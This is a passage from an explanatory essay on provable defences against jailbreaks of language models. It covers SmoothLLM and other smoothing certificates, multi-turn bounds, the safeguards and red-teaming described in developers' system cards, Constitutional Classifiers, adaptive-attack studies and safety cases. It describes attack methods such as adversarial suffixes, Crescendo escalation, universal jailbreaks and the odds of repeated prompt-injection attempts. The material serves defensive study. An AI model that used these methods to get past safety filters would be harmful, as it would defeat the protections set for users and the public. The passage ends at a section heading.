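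1. Make N copies of the prompt and change a random share q of the characters in each. One option is to replace them with random characters.
2. Run the language model on every copy and judge whether each answer is a jailbreak.
3. Take a majority vote and return one of the answers that agree with it.

The defence can be added to any language model without retraining, and Robey and colleagues report that it sharply reduced the success of four kinds of attack. Their certificate, however, assumes that the attack suffix is k-unstable, meaning that it fails whenever at least k of its characters change and works whenever fewer do. The attack then fails on a randomly altered copy of the prompt if at least k of the altered characters fall inside the suffix. The probability of this, α, can be found by counting, and α gives the probability that the attack fails on at least half of the N copies.

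Suppose the last 100 characters of a 240-character prompt are an adversarial suffix with k = 8. SmoothLLM changes 24 characters in each copy, and on average 10 of them are in the suffix. At least eight are in the suffix in about 86% of copies, so α = 0.86. With ten copies, the vote defeats the attack about 99.9% of the time.

SmoothLLM's guarantee is weaker than the certificates for images, which assume nothing about the attacker's method. It holds only for suffixes that are fragile in the assumed way, and the defender cannot know whether an attacker's next suffix will be.

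The assumption also fails for existing attacks. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how often attacks on Llama 2 and Vicuna still worked after a given number of random changes. They used suffixes from GCG and prompts from PAIR, a method in which one language model writes jailbreaks for another. The success rate declined gradually and did not drop to zero at any k. For GCG on Llama 2, with k randomly replaced characters, it roughly followed the curve

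0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

That gives about 30% with no changes and 4% after six, and it never falls below 1.3%.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore replaced k-unstable with (k, ε)-unstable, meaning the attack succeeds with probability at most ε once k or more characters of the suffix have changed. The lower bound on α is multiplied by 1 − ε. In the example above, an ε of 0.05 reduces α from 0.86 to 0.82 and the chance that ten copies defeat the attack from 99.9% to 99.6%.

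The new assumption is more realistic, but ε now comes from measurements of particular attacks on two models with 7 billion parameters. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that the curves may not hold for other attacks or models. They also assume that the attacker cannot see the random changes or adapt to them within a single run. The result is a useful estimate of how well SmoothLLM works against attacks like those already measured, but it provides little evidence about unseen attacks.

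Other smoothing defences alter the prompt without changing its meaning. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposes one and tests it against three attacks on three language models.

### Certified radii for smoothed detectors

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) certify detectors without making assumptions about the attack. The detectors are language models instructed to judge whether a prompt is harmful. The researchers randomly mask tokens in many copies of a prompt, or replace them with random ones, and estimate pA, the share of copies that the detector flags. The certificate bounds how far an attacker can lower this share by replacing d tokens.

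The calculation is a version of the knapsack problem, which is to choose the best items for a bag of limited capacity. Each possible altered copy is an item. Its weight is the probability of getting that copy from the original prompt, and its value is the probability of getting it from the attacker's prompt. The defender knows that the weights of the flagged copies add up to pA, but not which copies they are. In the worst case, the detector flags the copies with the least value per unit of weight, so the algorithm packs those first, until the bag holds a weight of pA. The total value in the bag is the smallest share of copies that the detector can flag after the attack. With Gaussian noise, the same calculation reproduces the formula of Cohen and colleagues for images.

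For masking, the result is simple. Suppose the process masks each token with a probability of 0.1. The original prompt and the attacker's prompt can produce the same copy only if the mask hides all d replaced tokens, which happens with probability 0.1^d. In the worst case, the detector misses every other copy of the attacker's prompt, so

share still flagged ≥ pA − (1 − 0.1^d).

For one replaced token, this lower bound is at most 0.1. A majority vote would need a bound above 0.5, so a detector that used one could not certify even one replaced token. Chen and colleagues instead count a prompt as harmful if the detector flags at least 46 in a million copies. Masking can then certify up to four replaced tokens, because 0.1⁴ is 100 in a million, which is above the threshold, and 0.1⁵ is 10 in a million, which is below it. When they raised the threshold to 0.1 in a smaller test, the average certified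 radius fell to zero.

A detector this sensitive could easily block harmless prompts. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold by checking it on a set of harmless prompts, but they say this check does not give an independent estimate of the false alarm rate.

They certified 50 AdvBench prompts with a million copies of each, at 99% confidence per prompt. The average certified radii were:

| Random change to the copies | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B | Limit estimated by hand |
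|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking tokens | 2.00 | 1.82 | 1.92 | 1.00 | 2.12 |
| Replacing tokens | 2.02 | 1.54 | 1.86 | 1.02 | 2.12 |
| Replacing characters | 3.84 | 3.16 | 3.24 | 2.25 | 4.04 |

The first two rows are measured in tokens and the last in characters. The last row uses SmoothLLM's method of altering text, with a certificate that does not need the k-unstable assumption.

A radius of two tokens is small, but the requests are short. If a request is harmful only because it combines a certain action with a certain target, an attacker who replaces both words no longer has a harmful request. Chen and colleagues counted these essential words in each prompt by hand and estimate that a detector that always agreed with a human reader could have an average radius of at most 2.12 tokens. GPT-4o's 2.02 is close to that limit. Longer prompts leave more room for improvement. When the researchers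 repeated each request five times and altered a quarter of the tokens, the estimated limit rose to 14.60, but the radius for Llama-3-8B with random replacement reached only 6.62.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues imitated an added suffix by keeping the first ten tokens of each prompt fixed, adding padding to the end and altering each later token, again with a probability of a quarter. With random replacement, Llama-3-8B had an average certified radius of 6.41 tokens. This radius counts only replacements within a region of fixed length. The certificate does not cover insertions or deletions, so it does not guarantee that the detector withstands any six tokens an attacker adds. Erase-and-check covers added tokens but not replaced ones.

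Chen and colleagues also tested defended language models against an attacker who knew the whole defence and could add 20 tokens. They used Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. With four deterministic defences, the refusal rate fell to 0% in eleven of the twelve pairings of model and defence, and to 2% in the other. With three randomised defences, including SmoothLLM, the models still refused 62% to 88% of the time.

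Chen and colleagues warn that the higher figures may not reflect real robustness. Randomness can hinder an attacker's search without removing the weakness, as Athalye and colleagues found for images. The certificates cannot settle the question because they cover about six replaced tokens on average, while the attacker in these tests controlled 20.

### Certified semantic smoothing

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) report much larger radii in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. Their method, certified semantic smoothing, makes copies of the input and hides a random selection of the user's tokens in each, leaving fixed parts such as the developer's instructions unchanged. The language model either refuses or complies with each copy, and the majority response determines the outcome. Models handle missing text poorly, so the researchers first trained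 Llama-3-8B on prompts with hidden tokens. With 70% of the user's tokens visible, they report that the success rate of GCG fell from 84.2% to 1.2% and that the average certified radius was 14.6 tokens.

The proof does not support the radius, but this does not affect the attack result. If each copy shows 70% of the tokens, a single replaced token appears in 70% of the copies. If that token is enough to make the model comply, the majority vote will be to comply.

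The formula in the proof gives the same answer. Let ρ be the probability that a copy hides all the replaced tokens. The proof requires the winning share of the vote to exceed the losing share by more than 2(1 − ρ). For one replaced token, ρ is 0.3, so the lead would have to exceed 1.4. No lead can be larger than 1, so the method certifies nothing at this setting. With only 10% of the tokens visible, the same condition allows a radius of at most six, whereas Cheng and colleagues report a median of 28.

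The printed theorem has a weaker condition, a lead above 1 − 2ρ, which does not follow from the proof. Even that condition cannot produce the reported average, because with 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence it allows at most seven replaced tokens when 70% of the tokens are visible.

Chen and colleagues get a positive radius with even more of the text visible because their detector has to flag only a tiny share of the copies, rather than a majority. This lower threshold increases the risk of false alarms.

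### Conversations with many turns

All the certificates so far cover a single prompt, but a user can also lead a model towards a harmful answer over several messages. The Crescendo attack, for example, starts with a harmless conversation and escalates step by step. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) try to extend certificates to this case in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*.

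The obvious way to extend a per-turn guarantee to a whole conversation is to multiply the probabilities. If every turn stays safe with probability at least p, whatever the attacker does within the permitted limits, then k turns all stay safe with probability at least p^k. With p = 0.95, the guarantee falls to 0.60 after 10 turns, 0.36 after 20 and 0.08 after 50. A developer who wanted to guarantee 0.9 could allow only two turns.

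Liu and colleagues propose two improvements. The first groups similar conversation states into clusters, because they expect most turns to stay within a cluster and to be safer than turns that move between clusters. In their example, a 20-turn conversation moves between clusters three times. Each of the 17 turns within a cluster is safe with probability 0.98, and each of the three moves is safe with probability 0.7, so the bound for the whole conversation is 0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³, or about 0.24. Using a worst-case value of 0.9 for every turn gives 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12.

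The second improvement uses what Liu and colleagues call safety persistence. Each state has a margin, its distance from the nearest unsafe state. Let β be a lower bound on the probability that a turn stays safe and keeps at least a set fraction of its margin. The bound for k turns is then β^k, which they present as better than p^k whenever β is larger than p. But by their own definitions β cannot be larger, because the worst-case probability of staying safe and keeping that much margin cannot exceed the worst-case probability of staying safe.

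Their final method combines the two ideas. They report these lower bounds on the probability that a whole conversation stays safe, next to the share of test conversations that did stay safe under attacks in the style of Crescendo:

| Model | 5 turns, multiplied | 5 turns, improved | 10 turns, multiplied | 10 turns, improved | Safe in tests, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 62% |
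| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 49% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 45% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 38% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 30% |

An inconsistency in the reported results gives good reason to treat the improved figures as estimates. The combined formula multiplies the cluster bound by factors no greater than 1, so it can never exceed that bound. But for Llama-2-7B over five turns, Liu and colleagues report 0.36 for the combined formula and 0.34 for the cluster bound alone.

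The formulas' inputs are also uncertain. Liu and colleagues formed the clusters from 500 safe conversations and estimated the probabilities from 100 samples per cluster. The theory requires the worst case over all permitted messages, which 100 random samples may well miss.

Liu and colleagues state that the guarantee covers an attacker whose message at each turn differs from a reference message by a limited amount, which was five character edits in the main experiments. It does not cover Crescendo, which works through the meaning of the messages. They take some reassurance from finding that models stayed safe more often than the bounds required even under such attacks. That finding is consistent with the bounds, but few results would contradict a bound as low as 0.08.

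### Bounds on what the model writes

A detector's certificate covers its verdict on a prompt, but the harm comes from the language model's answer. Chen and colleagues note that their bound could in principle apply to answers too, though they expect practical certificates for answers to be difficult. Two other methods work directly with the probability that a model produces a given text.

In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde and colleagues (2025) aim to guarantee that a model with a narrow job, such as answering customers' questions about a product, almost never produces text outside its domain, whatever the user types. They add a second language model, the guide, which has learned only from text within the domain and never sees the user's prompt.

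The main model writes an answer y to a prompt x with probability L(y|x), and the guide assigns the same text a probability G(y). The system releases the answer only if L(y|x) is at most c × G(y), where c is a limit that depends on the answer's length. Otherwise it tries again, up to T times, and then declines to answer. In a single try, the system cannot both write and release y with a probability above c × G(y). So for every possible prompt,

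probability of releasing y ≤ T × c × G(y).

If the guide G gives an off-topic answer a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, c is 10²⁰ and T is 1, then no prompt can raise the chance of that exact answer above 10⁻²⁰. The attacker cannot influence G, because G does not take the prompt as input. The guarantee therefore needs no norm ball and covers every jailbreak, including those in ordinary prose.

However, the bound applies to only one exact text at a time. The same harmful information can take a vast number of forms, and small bounds on each form can still add up to a large total. The method also relies on the guide assigning low probability to forbidden text. That is plausible for a customer service assistant, but a general-purpose model has no narrow domain on which to train a guide.

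*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the total probability of all the answers that have a certain property, but for one prompt at a time. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so a program can build a tree of possible answers and calculate the probability of each branch. A separate checker tests whether a text has the required property. If the finished branches that pass the check have a total probability of 0.55, those that fail have 0.30, and unfinished branches have the remaining 0.15, the true probability of a satisfactory answer is between 0.55 and 0.70. Each further step can narrow the range, and the bounds are valid whenever the program stops. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that their rule for choosing which branch to extend next is optimal.

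These bounds are exact, whereas an estimate from sampled answers can miss rare failures. Across three safety tasks and five language models, BEAVER certified up to 7.6 times more prompts as risky than a verifier based on sampling, and ran the model fewer times. The comparison counts proofs that a model is likely enough to fail, which are useful in red-teaming but do not guarantee safety.

BEAVER's bound also applies only to the exact prompt analysed, so it does not cover a version in which an attacker has changed a single word. Wadhwa and colleagues extend the method to statistical certificates for a distribution of prompts. These certificates describe typical use if the distribution matches it, but an attacker can choose the prompts on which the model does worst.

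## What developers deploy, and how the absence of proofs is known

A developer could add some of these certificates to a product today. Erase-and-check needs only an ordinary safety filter and enough computing power to run it many times on each prompt. Outsiders have to rely on what companies publish to learn whether developers do this. The main source is the system card, a report on a new model's abilities, test results and safeguards, usually released with the model.

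### Safeguards in the newest public documents

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a long chapter on safeguards. GPT-6 Astra is the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for severe risks. With the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If OpenAI had a proof that some of its safeguards hold, this launch would have been an obvious place to present it.

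The first layer is the model itself. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse forbidden requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and used adversarial training to make the refusals hold up against jailbreaks. It also trained the model to follow stricter limits, which OpenAI can switch on for accounts it considers risky.

A second group of safeguards works while the model is writing. Activation classifiers read the numbers the model's neurons compute. If these suggest the start of a harmful answer, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. OpenAI reserves this safeguard for higher-risk uses. In all conversations, fast classifiers look for messages about dangerous areas of biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and pass them to a slower "safety reasoner". This model is trained to sort answers by type of threat, and it blocks the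 high-risk ones.

The remaining layers are account controls, including programmes through which vetted security researchers and life-science organisations can use abilities that the safeguards otherwise block.

The safeguards chapter mentions no certificate or formal verification of a network, and neither do two shorter texts that OpenAI published around the launch, *Path to Astra* (2026) and *Safety overview* (2026). The closest thing to a guarantee is a score that OpenAI calls the "worst-case defender success rate". Automated attackers talk with the model over several turns and adapt their tactics, and the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. The test is demanding, but its "worst case" is the worst of the n attacks that were run, whereas the worst case in a certificate is the worst of all the inputs in the set it covers.

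Anthropic uses similar layers. Its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) explains that the company releases its strongest model in two forms. Fable is available to everyone and has classifiers that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it. In the next version, an older Claude model answers blocked requests to Fable, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

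The classifiers seem to provide much of the protection. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) covers tests in which the model carried out computer tasks as an agent, without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic temporarily gave the product version a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works on the classifiers' false alarms. The executive summaries of both cards describe safeguards and test results but no certificates.

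Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, came out in September 2026 with access limited at first to trusted cyber defenders, as The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model* reported. The table of contents of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists five kinds of mitigation:

- model training
- safeguards and interventions while the model runs
- monitoring and account enforcement after launch
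- "AI control", which covers monitoring and prevention
- trusted access

A later chapter evaluates the safeguards against misuse, with one part on coverage and another on robustness to jailbreaks in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological harm. None of these headings refers to certification or formal verification.

### How much the silence proves

This evidence is strongest for OpenAI, because it comes from a whole chapter on safeguards. The evidence for Anthropic and Google is weaker, because it comes from an executive summary or a table of contents, and the body of a document could describe a certificate that those parts don't mention.

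Even a complete public document leaves things out. OpenAI describes its chapter as a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report, which includes details that might help attackers. OpenAI's leadership used the internal report to judge that the safeguards were sufficient for launch. Google's report is 217 pages long, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Gemini 4 Argon* that he often had no way to tell what its scores meant.

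Developers' silence about certificates is still some evidence that they have none. Secrecy matters less for a certificate than for most safeguards, because the proof usually assumes an attacker who already knows everything about the network. Publishing the certified radius would show an attacker where the guarantee ends, but a developer could announce that it had a certificate without giving the radius. It would also have a commercial reason to announce it, since no competitor publicly claims to have one.

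OpenAI considers it likely that any model based on deep learning will have some universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work on many different forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. It aims to make them slow and expensive to find. A company that believes this is unlikely to have an unpublished proof that covers jailbreaks in general, though it could have a certificate for a small set of changes, such as 20 tokens added to the end of a prompt.

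Academic surveys cannot replace the companies' own accounts. Xu, Hu and colleagues, in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, divide defences into five types: filters on the prompt, instructions in the system prompt, fine-tuning, interventions while the model generates text, and filters on the answer. Certified defences have no category of their own, but the categories describe where a defence is applied, so a certified defence such as erase-and-check would count as a filter on the prompt.

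On this evidence, none of the three developers is publicly known to use certificates to protect a frontier language model. Private experiments are quite possible, but it is less likely that a product relies heavily on a certificate that its developer has not disclosed.

### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of one safeguard of this kind. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of safety filters named after a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English that state which kinds of content the filters should block and which they should allow. Examples of harmless content related to dangerous topics are important because a filter that learned only from dangerous examples might block all of chemistry.

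Real examples of dangerous requests are scarce, so the researchers had language models write the training data:

1. A model uses the constitution to write many prompts and answers, both harmful and harmless.
2. Other steps vary them, for example by translating them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. The filters learn to tell the two groups apart. A separate pool of harmless text helps to keep false alarms down.

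If a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the constitution, generate new data and train the filters again.

One filter reads the prompt before the main model answers. The other reads the answer as the model writes it and updates its estimate of harm with each token, so it can stop an answer partway through. An attacker needs a prompt that looks harmless, gets past both filters and the main model's own refusals, and still produces a useful answer.

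Anthropic invited outsiders to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that, on most of the questions, drew out as much detail as an unprotected model gives.

The early version blocked too many harmless requests to be practical, so the researchers built another and tested it automatically with 10,000 jailbreak prompts. The new filters cut the share of prompts that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. They refused only slightly more real traffic than the unfiltered model, but made the model about a quarter more expensive to run.

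The long human test was of the early, stricter filters, while the fall from 86% to 4.4% was measured on the practical version. Anthropic put a version of the practical system online in February 2025 and invited the public to break it. Within about a week, four participants had passed all eight levels of the challenge, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. One of the four used a universal jailbreak, which thousands of hours of attacks on the stricter version had not produced.

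The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), addresses the original design's weakness that a filter checking only the answer can miss harm that is obvious when the answer is read with the question. For instance, the answer may replace dangerous words with innocent ones. The new system classifies the question and answer together. To save computing power, a lightweight classifier screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more computation. The system also uses linear probes, which are very simple classifiers that read the main model's internal activations. OpenAI's activation classifiers for Astra also read internal activations.

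Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new system. No attack got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model gives. Like the earlier results, this result sets only an upper bound on the system's robustness.

### Tested defences under adaptive attack

Other defences for language models have done much worse under serious attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model will read, such as a web page). Most of the defences had come with reported attack success rates close to zero.

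Nasr and colleagues argue that those low rates came from weak tests. Researchers had often used a fixed list of old attacks, or automated attacks that took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted four general methods to each defence and gave them plenty of resources:

- gradient descent, as in most attacks on image classifiers
- reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes to write better attacks
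- random search, which varies a prompt and keeps the changes that help
- people, who look for weaknesses by hand

The attacks got past most of the twelve defences more than 90% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues found a similar pattern for image classifiers in 2020. The twelve-defence study doesn't show that a frontier developer's whole system would fail as often, because it tested defences one at a time, whereas a product combines several and can ban an account after repeated attempts.

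Government testers have attacked complete systems. The UK AI Security Institute (2025) reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, though the effort needed was rising. For requests related to biological misuse, its experts took about 10 minutes to break one model but more than seven hours to break another released six months later.

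OpenAI's results for Astra point in the same direction. One test used a fixed set of jailbreak prompts and measured how often the model refused, without the classifiers and monitors that protect the product:

| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol refused | GPT-6 Astra refused |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
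| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The comparison is biased in favour of the newer model because attacker models wrote these prompts specifically to jailbreak earlier GPT models. The low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, are therefore unsurprising. To avoid measuring only familiarity with the attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that had supplied none of Astra's training data. But a fixed set of prompts cannot adapt to the model's new defences as a determined attacker would.

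Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. Astra resisted 99.79% of hidden instructions in OpenAI's internal tests of prompt injection, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. If each attempt independently had the remaining 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and an 88% chance in 1,000. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may do better.

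Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, used 1,810 selected prompt injections to estimate how often at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a given scenario. The estimate was 8.5% for Astra with safeguards on, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker would still succeed in about one scenario in twelve with only 15 attempts.

Scores also depend heavily on who writes the questions. On OpenAI's own set of severe biology prompts, the Astra model alone received a safety score of 0.998 out of 1. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a version with safeguards on its own set and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse. The sets differ in content and in what counts as a failure, so neither result shows that the other is wrong. They show why a single percentage from a test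 is weak evidence of how a model will handle requests outside that test.

OpenAI searched extensively for universal jailbreaks before the launch. One part of its automated search used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor, or nearly 23 years on a single A100, counting only the computing used by the model under attack. Weaknesses were easier to find because the attackers could see Astra's private reasoning and the internal rules of its safeguards, which ordinary users cannot see.

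The search found further jailbreaks, which got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then added mitigations. Four private red-teaming companies also tested the safeguards and received feedback on which stage had blocked each attempt. None of them reported a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, which require an attack to get past the policies and leave the model able to do the forbidden work well. Anthropic similarly reports that it has found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

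### What developers do after a break

Developers expect some attacks to succeed, so they have routines for dealing with them. OpenAI asks testers to submit the full record of a successful attack so its staff can reproduce it. The company then tries to block the attack and adds it to a collection of known jailbreaks, which it reruns on later models. In tests before launch, Astra's safeguards showed no material loss of protection against the old jailbreaks, and systematic variations on them produced no successful exploits on the benchmark.

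Retraining is meant to stop a wider range of attacks than blocking one prompt does. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to generate new attacks and trains the model to resist them. Developers who use a constitutional classifier can add the new type of attack to its synthetic training data. Both methods may also help against similar attacks, but not necessarily against new kinds.

Some jailbreaks are discovered only after release. OpenAI has a 24/7 rapid-response programme to investigate them and is working with other companies on a common scale for rating them. When an account passes a risk threshold, automated systems and sometimes people review it. OpenAI can then apply stricter filters, withdraw access to the riskiest abilities or ban the user. Businesses that serve their own customers through a single OpenAI account can attach an identifier to each customer's requests, so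 that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off everyone else.

This approach treats a single bad answer as less serious than a long campaign. For biological weapons, OpenAI assumes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so refusals, blocks and bans can together be a real obstacle even if each sometimes fails. Cybersecurity is harder to protect this way. OpenAI's threat model includes people who divide a harmful project into steps that may each look too harmless to block, and spread them over several sessions, accounts and products.

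Developers also adjust filters to block less. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. This may well be true, because a better classifier can raise fewer false alarms without missing more attacks. But a filter that missed more attacks would also block less, so the drop in blocks can't confirm the claim, and outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's red-teaming. With a certified filter, the company could publish the certified accuracy before and after the change.

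### Safety cases

Developers need a way to decide from these tests whether to release a model. Several have turned to the safety case, a practice from industries where failures can kill people. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and proposed safety cases as one way to do so. "Safe enough" here means that the system poses no unacceptable risk, which does not require its safeguards to be unbreakable.

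Google includes safety cases in its Frontier Safety Framework, which Google DeepMind has revised three times since May 2024, most recently in April 2026. According to ConductAtlas's summary, the framework requires a safety case showing that severe risks from critical capabilities have fallen to an acceptable level. A corporate governance body must approve it before the model becomes generally available.

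Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is an example of such an argument. It mostly covers misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions, rather than misuse by customers. The core argument has eight claims, some with subclaims. One is that models are "unlikely" to have strong hidden capabilities. Another is that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely", which Anthropic supports with its experience of earlier models, its training methods and its tests of current models. The report also lists ways the argument could fail, for example if models have stronger hidden capabilities than Anthropic believes.

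A safety case can use words such as "unlikely" and still cite a proof as evidence for one of its claims, alongside test results and expert judgement. For example, a developer could support a claim that its filter resists added text by citing the certified accuracy of erase-and-check, but it would need other evidence for everything the certificate does not cover. In the public documents, developers rely entirely on evidence other than proofs.

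## Five explanations of the gap

Kumar and colleagues published erase-and-check in 2023, so developers have had time to cite a certificate in a safety case. There are at least five explanations for why none has done so publicly. Four come from researchers who were mainly arguing about what their field should work on, and who explain companies' choices only indirectly. The fifth comes from developers' own documents and is partly inferred from what the developers build.

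### The work is unfinished

Mangal and colleagues concede that ten years of research had produced little visible effect by 2023. Companies were deploying models that adversarial examples could fool, and few had adopted certified defences. They still consider the research worthwhile and think certified models have a good chance of one day meeting the requirements for real-world use.

Their case for robustness goes beyond security. They imagine a classifier that has learned to label a cat as a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture, which no person would accept as a reason. An adversarial example reveals the same fault, because a meaningless change alters the answer. They doubt that larger models and more data will fix this. Adversarial examples are so unlike natural inputs that collecting more natural inputs might not cover them, and the largest models of the time still had the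 problem.

Critics had long objected that real attackers don't keep to a norm ball. Mangal and colleagues reply that resistance to small changes is a minimum requirement for any model in a security-critical role. The same mathematics can also cover some larger changes. A rotated photograph differs greatly from the original pixel by pixel, but a verifier can bound the change by the angle of rotation instead. Mangal and colleagues see no way to write a general rule for when two inputs mean the same thing. A second neural network could judge the similarity, but an attacker could then fool both networks at once.

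They doubt that complete verification will ever handle large networks, and want developers to train networks with a small, known Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. If the margin between the top class and any rival can change by at most K for each unit the input moves, an input with margin Δ keeps its label everywhere within a distance of Δ/K. With a margin of 3 and a K of 2, the certified radius is 1.5. The developer computes K once, after training, so certifying a new input takes little more than running the network and dividing two numbers.

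Leino, a member of the group, proved that accuracy need not suffer in principle. If inputs with different labels lie at least 2ε apart, some function classifies them all correctly, is robust to changes of up to ε, and has an exact radius that this simple division gives. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find such a function, and Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that the function may need a much larger network.

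The standard attention mechanism in language models has no Lipschitz constant. Mangal and colleagues suggest that "Lipschitz transformers", redesigned to have one, could make some security guarantees possible for language models. On this view, certificates are missing because researchers have not yet built the right networks. Kaulen, who complained in 2026 that verification has become a bottleneck, also treats the obstacle as one that better tools could remove.

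### Harm has no definition and attackers have no limit

*Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the difficulty lies in the problem itself. The four researchers, from Anthropic and ETH Zurich, include Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who had broken many of the defences for image classifiers.

One explanation is that certified defences were possible for images because researchers had defined the task exactly. The attacker could change each pixel by up to, say, 8/255, and succeeded if the model gave the wrong label. Jailbreaks have no comparably exact limit on what the attacker can change, or definition of success.

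An attack on a language model now counts as successful if it gets a "harmful" answer, but nobody has a formal definition of harm. Until someone defines it exactly, a verifier can't prove that a model avoids it. Early studies searched answers for certain phrases. Later ones used another language model as a judge, and many of these judges count anything other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. People find harm hard to judge too, since someone without expertise may not be able to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

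The limit on the attacker disappears for a different reason. If someone replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, the correct label changes, so a new label from the classifier is not a failure. Researchers therefore used the norm ball to keep the attacker close to the original picture. But developers never want a language model to give a harmful answer, whatever the prompt, so there is no original prompt that the attacker must stay close to. Attackers use role-play, persuasion, gibberish and very long prompts, and those who have the weights can retrain the model.

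Allowing every possible prompt doesn't produce a good definition either, because a user who asks a model to repeat a harmful text gets harmful output without finding a weakness or learning anything new.

Rando and colleagues conclude that there is "little hope" of building defences for language models on principled foundations. If they are right, faster verifiers would not bring certificates into use, because there would be nothing suitable for them to prove. They still recommend studying small, well-defined problems for scientific understanding, and ask researchers to state in each paper whether it aims at understanding or at real-world security.

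### Certificates can mislead the people who rely on them

Cullen and colleagues are more hopeful about certificates than Rando and colleagues, but object to how researchers present them. The "(Yet)" in the title of Cullen and colleagues' paper, *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, suggests that certificates could improve, and they describe the paper as a call to arms for their own field.

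Every input within the certified radius gets the same label as the original input. Papers often present the radius as a safe distance from the nearest adversarial example, but this is true only if the original label was right, and a company running a live service can't tell whether it was.

Words such as "guarantee" and "certified defence" hide the difference. A company that believes its model is certified against attack may see no need for other protections and end up less secure than before. Cullen and colleagues call this risk "security theater". They think the only certification result a company can reliably act on is a failure to certify an input. They consider the reply that partial protection is better than none, but think false confidence would probably draw attention away from stronger measures.

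They also think researchers give potential users too little information to choose a method. A radius of 2 means little without knowing the dataset, because every input may lie within 2 of its neighbours in one dataset and none may in another. Few papers compare the memory and time that different kinds of certificate need. VNN-COMP offers such comparisons, but not for randomized smoothing or Lipschitz methods. It is also unclear what a company's security staff should do with a radius. Most of the code is still research software.

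Cullen and colleagues point to OpenDP as a model. This open project turned the mathematics of differential privacy into carefully checked software for general use. By this account, certificates could become useful without major mathematical advances if researchers plainly stated the limits of certificates and built dependable tools.

### The proof belongs around the model

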